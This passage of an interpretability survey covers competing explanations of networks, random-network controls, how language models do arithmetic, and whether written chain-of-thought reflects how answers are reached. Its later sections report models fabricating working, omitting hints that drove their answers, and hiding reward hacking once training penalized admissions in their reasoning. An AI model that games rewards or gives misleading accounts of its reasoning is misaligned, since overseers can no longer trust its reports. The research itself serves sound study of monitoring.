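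Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map matches the two, and they recognize that the theorem makes this condition very easy to meet. But they think a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has examined. If Alpaca really compares a price with a lower and an upper limit, it should do the same when the prices are in Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether a model would get such variants right.

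### Every explanation of a tiny network

Several explanations can fit the same network even without elaborate maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed in different ways, with different intermediate results. One way is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and accept either.

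When the researchers started with circuits, they found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 interpretations each as combinations of logic gates, or 45,543 in all. When the researchers started with algorithms instead, they tried two, and both fitted the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in 159 different placements altogether.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a bigger network that tells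 handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate the problem for anyone who wants to know whether an answer was derived. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but the location of an intermediate result doesn't matter as long as the result causes the answer. XOR is also unusually easy to fit because it has only four input combinations and two possible answers. A wrong algorithm for three-digit addition would have far more chances to fail. Still, two different algorithms got perfect scores on the same network, and nobody has shown that this stops happening in large models.

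### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had used a standard analysis that runs many tests without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some patterns in the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at a threshold that chance alone passes 5% of the time. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

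A standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, but it wouldn't change what the probe's accuracy means. Even random layers produce activations that depend on which words went in, so a probe can pick up on the words themselves. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, which cover many of the problems in earlier experiments too:

| Failure | Example |
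|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the sample or on chance | The correlations in random BERT |
| Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | A probe that outputs a single number, used on digits that the model arranges in a circle |
| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two algorithms for XOR in one network |
| Mismatch: the measurement doesn't test the claim | A probe decodes a sum, and a researcher concludes that the model uses it |

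More data of the same kind mainly reduces estimation error. If two algorithms both fit perfectly, repeating the test will not distinguish them.

### Two routes to one answer

Non-identifiability can arise when there is too little evidence to choose between explanations, which the paper calls underspecification. This mainly affects probes, since many classifiers can predict the same labels. Non-identifiability can also arise when the network has several routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself. This is overdetermination, and it mainly affects circuits and experiments that disable components.

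The paper illustrates overdetermination with a system that has one input, either 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both are therefore all perfectly faithful. A preference for small circuits eliminates the one with both components, which is the correct one, and gives no reason to choose between the other two.

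A different intervention shows that both A and B matter. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit with only A.

Researchers can reduce underspecification by limiting the kinds of explanation they allow, for example to simple probes. For overdetermination, they need more varied interventions, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which ones will distinguish the routes.

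The Dallas question may well be a case of this, since Claude seems to have both a direct link from Dallas to Austin and a route through Texas. A researcher who found a circuit containing only one of these would miss half of the mechanism, and would conclude either that Claude derived the answer through Texas or that it took a shortcut.

### Comparing with a random network

The simplest protection against dead salmon is a random-network control. Researchers run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights, and calculate:

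p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Control tasks for probes change the labels instead of the network, so they test whether a probe can memorize rather than what an untrained network would show.

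*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments with 100 random networks each. In all three, the trained models looked impressive compared with guessing.

| What the probe predicted | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|
| Sentiment of a review, in BERT | None |
| Parts of speech, in BERT | Only the middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place, in Pythia-160M | The final layers |

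For the place names, the researchers kept Pythia's trained token table and randomized only the layers. A probe accounted for about 45% of the variation in location using the table alone, 38% after the random layers, and slightly more than from the table alone after the trained layers. Most of the location information a probe can recover from Pythia's last layer was therefore already in the token table.

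The probe's accuracy on sentiment is poor evidence that BERT's layers computed any information about it. BERT may still have such information, and the later layers did show a trend in the right direction. Other findings, including those of Ye and colleagues on school mathematics problems, pass the test by a wider margin.

The control is also useful for causal abstraction. If a non-linear map matches random Pythia models almost perfectly, a trained model can't do noticeably better, so its match isn't evidence that it implements the algorithm. But the control only rules out the possibility that the analysis would have found the same thing in any network. A trained network could score better than every random one and still fit two incompatible algorithms.

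### Prediction and control

Some researchers think explanations don't have to be unique, as long as they help people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously and point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics are based on different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also leans toward this view, but recommends that researchers state their assumptions and report every explanation that fits.

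This is sensible for many purposes. Someone who wants to stop a model from giving a certain kind of answer can use any intervention that reliably does so, whether or not it matches how the model normally works. But predicting answers isn't enough to show whether a system derived them, because Block's machine and the version with two tables give the same answers.

Being able to control a model's internal values can also mislead researchers. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. It stores whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but the two stored values imply it. For example, if the first pair matches and the answer is "true", the second pair must match too. A map can therefore relabel the stored values as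 "first pair matches" and "second pair matches", and a researcher can control each one perfectly.

The patch can change "first pair matches" without changing the other variable only if it also overwrites the stored answer. Changing only the circuit's record of the first pair has no effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues still count this as implementation in their minimal sense, though they grant that we might not want to explain the circuit's success that way. Under the four-part definition, the answer isn't derived from the two comparisons, because neither causes it in an ordinary run.

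Researchers can sometimes tell whether an answer was derived without finding the one true explanation, because they only need to know the intermediate results. If every explanation that survives testing includes Texas as an intermediate result, it doesn't matter which of them is right. If one of them leaves Texas out, researchers need to find an intervention for which it predicts a different answer from the rest.

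## Arithmetic by rules of thumb and by algorithm

Researchers know more about how networks do arithmetic than about almost any other task, partly because every question has one right answer and new questions are easy to make up. The networks they have studied range from a small one that carries out a complete algorithm to large models that combine thousands of partial rules.

### Adding on a circle

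The clearest case of derivation is a network that can only do modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. So 100 + 50 gives 37, much as ten o'clock plus five hours gives three o'clock. The main network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it can't have been recalling those answers.

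It adds by turning numbers into angles:

1. Convert each number n to the angle 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number, the frequency. Represent the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. Combine the angles x and y of the two numbers, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle.

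Adding 113 to a number turns its angle through k full circles, so 150 and 37 have the same angle and the network never has to subtract 113. But a single frequency doesn't separate the answers well. With k = 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 would score about 1.4.

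Nanda and colleagues found the cosines and sines of the combined angles in the MLP's activations, where they accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation along the directions that the output depends on. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss by 70%. The combined angles are intermediate results that change with the question and cause the answer. The range is also small enough to test every question in it.

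The same network is an example of grokking. It memorized the answers to its training questions during its first 1,400 passes through them. Over the next 8,000 passes it gradually built the algorithm, but its accuracy on new questions jumped only after that, as it lost the memorized answers. Its answers to the training questions stayed correct while their cause changed from memorization to the algorithm.

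*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that networks trained with different settings can solve the same task by a qualitatively different mechanism.

A network can also reuse an addition mechanism inside a longer task. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on questions such as "b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with sums that wrap around at 59. They withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training, whether written as numbers or as letters. The model still answered 99.4% of the withheld sums in a test set correctly. Attention fetches the value of b, and the MLP then adds the two numbers the same way it does when the question contains no letters.

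### How small boosts add up to 158

Llama 3 8B learned arithmetic from ordinary text. To find out how it answers "226 - 68 =", Nikankin and colleagues replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation from an unrelated question, such as "21 + 17 =". They measured how much this lowered the probability of 158 and raised that of 38. They repeated this on many questions and identified a circuit for arithmetic, made up of a few attention heads and all the MLPs. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operations and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

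That circuit still contains most of the model's parameters, so they went on to patch individual neurons. From layer 16 onwards, where the answer first becomes decodable at the equals sign, about 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer were enough for high faithfulness. They then compared each neuron's responses with a list of simple rules:

| Kind of rule | Example from Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|
| Range | The result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180 |
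| Remainder | The result of a subtraction is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The result of an addition has 5 as its tens digit |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers in a subtraction are the same, so the answer is 0 |

A fifth kind, found only in division, favours a small set of unrelated answers. Some neurons respond to just one of the numbers in the question, and these often supply information to later layers instead of favouring an answer directly.

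No single rule picks out 158, but several together can. In this simplified example, each rule adds 1 to the logit of every answer that fits it:

| Answer | 150 to 180 | Tens digit 5 | Last digit 8 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 168 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A lead of 1 makes 158 only 2.7 times as probable as 168. If four neurons follow each rule, the lead is 4, which makes 158 about 55 times as probable as 168.

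Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. This figure is somewhat generous, because they tried many rules on each neuron and accepted a 60% overlap between the questions that fit the rule and those that activated the neuron most. Their removal tests are better evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on questions that fit the rule by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other questions. In a second test, disabling neurons chosen only by the rules that a particular question fits lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons that follow other rules.

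They also compared 50 questions the model got right with 50 it got wrong. The questions it got wrong matched slightly more neurons on average, so the errors weren't due to a shortage of rules. But those neurons' combined boost to the correct answer was a little smaller.

Pythia-6.9B accumulated its rules gradually, and disabling them ruined its arithmetic at every stage of training the researchers examined. Unlike the modular addition network, it showed no sign of replacing one method with another.

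A neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if the model has already computed roughly how large the result is. The rule describes when the neuron responds, but these experiments don't show how the model computes that rough size.

### Periodic number features

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, offer part of an answer for sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found that all three represent a number a roughly as:

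helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The brackets contain nine numbers: a itself, and a cosine and sine for each period T. The table C, which the researchers fitted to the activations, maps these nine numbers to the thousands of numbers in the residual stream. The cosine and sine for each period give the position of a on a circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, 38 and 48 are at the same point because they have the same last digit.

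The proposed method of addition is to add the angles on each circle, as the small network does. For 38 + 45:

| Period | Angle of 38 | Angle of 45 | Combined angle | What it implies about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 216° | 0° | 216° | It leaves 3 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 288° | 180° | 108° | Its last digit is 3 |
| 100 | 136.8° | 162° | 298.8° | Its last two digits are 83 |

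The circle with period 100 would be enough if the angles were exact. But 83 and 84 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error could turn one into the other. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and 180° apart on the one with period 2.

To test whether GPT-J uses this representation, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the fitted formula's output instead of a number's real activation. Patching in the real activation raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34, compared with 7.21 for the formula and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. At the equals sign, the activations in the middle layers increasingly matched the formula for a + b. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 seem to build this representation from those of a and b, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

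This is good evidence that the model represents the sum in this form before it answers, but the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the angles. They suspect the model combines them using trigonometric identities like those in the small network. The formula was also less successful on other tasks. For whole-number division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, it did worse than a general statistical summary of the activations with the same number of dimensions.

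The two accounts of arithmetic are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron whose response has a period of 10 and peaks at 3 responds most to sums that end in 3, so Nikankin and colleagues would probably classify it as following a digit rule. A neuron with a longer period would look like it follows a range rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features are part of the mechanism, though not all of it. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that adding angles may be one of several methods that a model uses together.

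### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The model does not use the small network's method, though that method would seem ideal for months. Earlier probing had found that the model arranges months in a circle, with December next to January, so it could answer by moving halfway round.

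The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find directions for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the result. The model combines the first two in the MLP of layer 18, at the last position of the question. The researchers then patched between different tasks:

- When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Such patches produced the predicted month about as often as the model normally answers correctly.
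- When they moved the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition question, the model tended to answer 14. This worked for more than 60% of the questions about months, counting cases in which the model printed 114 instead.

The second patch never made the model more likely to name a month. The confusion between 14 and 114 would make sense if the model were mostly using circles with periods up to 100, where the two numbers fall at the same point.

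A learned direction can create an effect that the model doesn't normally have, but that explanation is less likely here because the researchers trained the directions separately for each task, and nothing in that training rewarded patches between tasks.

The model represents the months as a circle, but not where it does the addition. Probes found the circle at the name of the starting month in every layer. At the last position, they couldn't reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs in layer 18. The patches also distinguished a sum of 3 from a sum of 15, though both mean March and would be the same point on a circle of 12. The model's mistakes also suggest that it doesn't add by moving around a circle, since passing December would then be no harder than passing any other month. It was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time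 when the sum was greater.

In many of the wrong answers, the model had computed the correct sum. Twenty months after October is June, because 10 + 20 is 30 and 30 − 24 is 6. On questions like this that the model got wrong, patching into an addition question revealed the correct sum in 63% of interventions. That is about the same as the success rate over all the questions about months, so most of the errors probably arose in converting the sum to a month.

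The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Disabling them lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the MLP lowered it only to 86%. Smaller groups drawn almost entirely from these 28 perform the addition for months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has a period of 12 to match the months of the year. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as the month before or after the right one.

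Some of the evidence is weaker. When the researchers changed the sum by adjusting only its periodic features, they had to exaggerate those features tenfold, which may have put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. For weekdays, the patches gave sensible results only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1. The researchers chose that numbering after seeing the results and can't explain it. They also didn't study how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

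### Symbols, word problems and code

If these neurons do arithmetic, they should be active whatever format the problem takes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models by writing the same problems as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those that ranked high in all three.

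For addition and subtraction, 100 to 500 top neurons per layer were enough to bring the model close to its full performance if attention and the earlier layers stayed intact. Disabling the shared neurons seriously hurt performance, but disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

Naganna and colleagues also looked at problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from different activation states in one shared circuit. The patch is weaker evidence for this than the high percentages make it seem, because these neurons help write the answer at the last position. Patching them may simply copy the answer without showing what went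 wrong in the failed run.

The three formats share most of the neurons used for answering, but the rules those neurons match are less stable. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, though there was much partial overlap. A label such as "responds to results in this range" may therefore describe a neuron accurately in only one format.

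### Sums written one digit at a time

Llama 3 can print 158 as one token, but many other models write each digit separately, starting from the left. The schoolbook method starts from the right, because each column may carry into the next. A model that writes the leftmost digit first has to account for carries from the other columns before it has written any of their digits.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, suggest how Qwen3-4B does this when it adds three ten-digit numbers. A shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, shows the idea. The tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the hundreds column receives:

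carry = whole part of (14/10 + 11/100) = whole part of 1.51 = 1

The hundreds add up to 5, and the carry makes 6, the first digit of 651. Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a noisy estimate of the carry before it is rounded down, here 1.51. A small error wouldn't change the carry in this case, but if the true value were 0.98, the same error could produce a false carry. This account fits the model's mistakes, which are typically off by one and concentrated where the value is close to a whole number. Most of the evidence comes from probes and maps of the activations, so it is weaker than the patching results for arithmetic with months.

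Gemma 4 12B also seems to compute a whole result before it writes the first digit. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) took pairs of results with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57, and exchanged them along directions that don't affect the next token. Gemma still wrote the same first digit, but its second digit matched the other result in 77.6% of cases.

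Gemma's representations of numbers are less periodic than Llama's. The 11 most periodic directions among those that carry the result recovered only 23% of the full effect in Gemma, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Not all language models, therefore, use the circles to represent sums.

### Whether the rules add up to derivation

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that Llama 3 8B does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. There are good reasons not to call this derivation. The rules are not steps in any standard method, and they have no order, so the model doesn't have to find any particular result first and then use it. A real algorithm, properly carried out, would also be right every time, but the model gets 16% of multiplications wrong.

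But the modular addition network's five frequencies have no order either, and any one of them alone barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. The network still carries out an algorithm, because the frequencies together determine the answer. Properties of a sum can also determine it together. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough size with an exact last digit, which is a sound method if the estimate is off by less than 5. Occasional errors don't rule out derivation either, since a person can follow the schoolbook method and make a slip.

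How the model arrives at each property matters more. The sum of any two whole numbers is even if both are even or both are odd. A neuron that responds in exactly those cases supplies an intermediate result that changes whenever it should. A neuron that responds in most but not all of those cases supplies only a hint. An answer meets the four-part definition if it depends mainly on such intermediate results and they are enough to determine it. An answer that depends mainly on hints is a well-informed guess.

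By this standard, Llama 3.1 8B derives most of its sums of numbers up to 100. Its activations represent the sum through several remainders, and disabling the neurons that compute these remainders ruins its addition. Moving the representation of a sum into another question changes the answer as predicted. The model gets 97% of all 10,000 such questions right.

The evidence for subtraction is weaker, because removing neurons shows that they contribute to the answer, but not that changing one property would change the answer to match. A direct test would be to copy the model's representation of the last digit from a subtraction whose answer ends in 3, insert it while the model computes "226 - 68 =", and see whether the model prints 153 instead of 158. The evidence is even weaker for multiplication and division, because the periodic formula fits them less well and many division answers are easy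 to guess.

These conclusions also depend on the size of the numbers. GPT-J got 80.5% of sums up to 99 + 99 right with instructions in the prompt, and 23% of sums of numbers up to 300 without them. The change of prompt may explain some of that gap, but a rule that works only for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't apply to larger answers. Llama 3 also splits numbers above 1,000 into several tokens, so it needs another method to add or subtract them.

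## Accounts in words of how the answer was reached

The easiest way to find out how a model reached an answer is to read its own explanation. Many models write out their working before they answer, and any chatbot will explain an answer afterwards if asked. Researchers have also built systems that translate a model's activations into sentences. All of these accounts share the weakness that a language model, like a person, can usually make up a plausible route from a question to a given answer.

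### A sum, a cosine and a square root

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the result and one for its last digit. It gets the rough size partly from features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such help.

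Claude's explanation describes a correct way to get 95, but not the one Claude used. Claude also gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Claude may still have derived the answer, but from different intermediate results than those in the explanation.

A model can also make up the working it writes before its answer. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one in its activations. This alone is fairly weak evidence, because their method captures only part of what the model computes. Prompts that included a hint about the answer gave stronger evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the hint was 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and Anthropic's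 researchers traced this value back to the hint, which showed that Claude had picked a number that would lead to 4.

On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, Claude's activations represented the step it wrote down, finding the square root of 64. A reader can't tell from the written steps alone whether the model performed them.

### Changing the working

Researchers can test whether a model's written working affects its answer by altering the working. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut models' working short, put mistakes into it or reworded it, and found that on many tasks the answer didn't change. Cox's *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which a researcher changed a number in the working by up to 3 and some GPT models still reached the right answer.

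Suppose a model solves the problem about 12 boxes of 8 pencils by writing "12 × 8 = 96" and then "96 - 20 = 76". A researcher changes 96 to 98 in the first line and lets the model continue from there. If it answers 78, the answer depends on the written number. If it answers 76, it may have ignored the working, or it may have corrected the mistake. Barez and colleagues describe models correcting mistakes without mentioning it. For example, a model might calculate the long side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, then use 13 a few lines later.

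If the answer does change, the model uses the text, but the text may still leave out something important. In the cosine example, Claude's answer might well depend on the 0.8 it wrote, even though the 0.8 came from the hint.

Training a model to write more faithful working, meaning working that reflects how it reaches its answer, may not solve the problem. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, penalized unfaithful working and found that the answers often still didn't depend on the content of the working, even when it was long and detailed.

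### When the answer becomes fixed

If a model settles on its answer before it starts writing, the steps it writes out can't be how it reached that answer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) looked for when the answer appears inside the model, using problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" The model writes out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. They trained a separate probe for each layer and position to predict the value of each letter, which was always a single digit.

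In an earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (2024), they had concluded that models solve one-step parts of a problem, such as B, before they start writing. In the final version they changed the test so that no sum in the probes' training data, such as 2 + 3, appeared in the test questions. The results for Qwen2.5 7B changed a great deal:

| Value | Decodable before the working, earlier version | Decodable before the working, final version | Decodable during the working, final version |
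|---|---|---|---|
| B (one step) | 99.7% | 50.5% | 100% |
| A (two steps) | 54.7% | 17.9% | at least 97% |

Only about 110 sums and differences of two digits have a one-digit result, so the earlier probes could have memorized the result for each pair. This is probably why they seemed to find B so early. In the final version, B could be decoded reliably only just before the model wrote it. Eight other models showed much the same pattern.

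Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching. They kept the text of the working fixed and replaced activations, one equation and four layers at a time, with those from a different problem. Patching the later part of the working could change the final answer to the other problem's answer, while patching the question had little effect.

An experiment in the earlier version supports the same conclusion more directly. The researchers patched activations in the question so that they carried a different number, and let the model write its own working. The final answer changed to match the new number in all 2,000 problems. When they instead made the model continue from the original working, the answer never changed. The number in the question therefore affected the answer only through what the model wrote.

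Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report evidence for the opposite view, that models often settle on an answer before writing any working. Cox's earlier experiments included questions about sports, which a model can answer from memory. On a logic task that required several steps, the answer was hard to predict in advance with probes, as it was in arithmetic. Whether the working matters seems to depend on whether the model could have answered without it, which would reconcile the two results.

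### Working that the model needs

The best case for trusting a model's written steps comes from hard problems. On the SOCRATES questions, GPT-4o almost always failed when it had to answer immediately and almost always succeeded when it could write out its steps. A gap that large shows that the written steps helped it reach the answers.

A model's written working might raise its score even if the content doesn't matter, just as meaningless filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions. A fair comparison would therefore give the model filler of the same length as its working. If the score stays low with filler, the model needs the content of its working.

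Even when a model needs to write down its intermediate results to reach an answer, its working may be incomplete. The model may have chosen its method for a reason it doesn't mention.

### What the working leaves out

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a model's written reasoning to be faithful. The steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the written reasoning must disclose every critical cause of the answer, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is odd, as they partly concede, because a model that makes a mistake and writes it down has reported its reasoning accurately.

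Much of the evidence on disclosure comes from planted hints. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added an answer to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether the model's working mentioned it. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this test is too strict. A transformer does many things in parallel, so any description in words has to leave some of them out, and an omission doesn't make the rest false. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, adds that mentioning a hint usually wouldn't help the model solve the problem. The hint may just bias the model's reasoning toward one option.

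A result from Cornish and Rogers (2025) fits this explanation. They gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek R1, which acknowledged strong misleading hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A misleading hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so there is some reason for the model's account to mention it. But the objection doesn't help someone who wants to know whether an answer was derived. If the model would have answered differently without the hint, an account that omits the hint leaves out the cause that matters most.

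Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for similar problems without planting anything. They asked models 4,834 pairs of questions that differed only in the order of two items. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River. The river is in India and the salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the answers are no and yes. Gemini answered no to the first question 99% of the time, reasoning correctly about hemispheres. It also answered no to the second 63% of the time, and in one reply argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

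Under a strict definition, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this way on 13.5% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04%. The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls, which would produce contradictions without any hidden preference for yes or no. In only 18% of the contradictory pairs did the typical model change its argument while keeping the same facts, so differences in recall could explain most of the contradictions.

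Their other experiment is closer to the problem of lucky answers. They gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students, and examined only the correct answers. They looked for clearly illogical steps that the argument depended on and that the model never acknowledged as gaps. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2a<sup>n</sup> + 3b<sup>n</sup> = 4c<sup>n</sup> has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that n = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. The correct answer is n = 1, but the model's working doesn't prove it, and someone would guess the same answer after those two attempts.

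The researchers give a baseline rate of 18.8% for such steps. The rate was 65% when they had models redo problems that had already produced a confirmed case, so some problems seem more likely than others to lead to these steps. For all three developers, models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary models. The strongest models recognized the same steps as illogical when asked about them in a separate conversation, which suggests that they didn't simply lack the ability to spot the gap.

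Memorized solutions don't explain all of this, since the same thing happened on an exam held after the models' training data ended. A model might also have found a valid argument without writing it down, though that seems unlikely on problems this hard. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written working is more useful for identifying bad answers than for certifying good ones. This seems right, because an illogical step is a good reason to doubt that the working produced the answer, but a logical step could have been added afterwards.

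### Penalizing what the model admits

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. In that run, a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (earning a good score by a trick instead of doing the task) acted on the model's written reasoning.

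The model's use of words associated with such tricks fell by 61% during training. But signs of the tricks in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of tricks it used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the working, the model mentioned the tricks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the drop in mentions, though two small runs aren't enough to estimate how large the effect would be in other models. If training has penalized admissions, the lack of any is also weaker evidence that a model used no tricks.

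### Translating activations into sentences

Because working can leave things out, researchers would like a description that comes from the activations themselves. The logit lens gives only single words, and Patchscopes depends on an unmodified model to interpret an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models specifically for the job at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

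1. The verbalizer receives one activation, inserted where a word would normally go in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original activation.

The training signal is the squared difference between the original activation and the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. Researchers measure the result as:

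variance explained = 1 − (error of the reconstruction ÷ error of always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the two parts probably don't rely on a hidden code in the wording.

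Nothing in this training requires the descriptions to be true. The researchers first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries of the text that came before each activation, because otherwise it wrote nonsense. It therefore starts out describing what the model has read rather than what the model is computing. The descriptions contain false claims at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce it. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several positions in the text.

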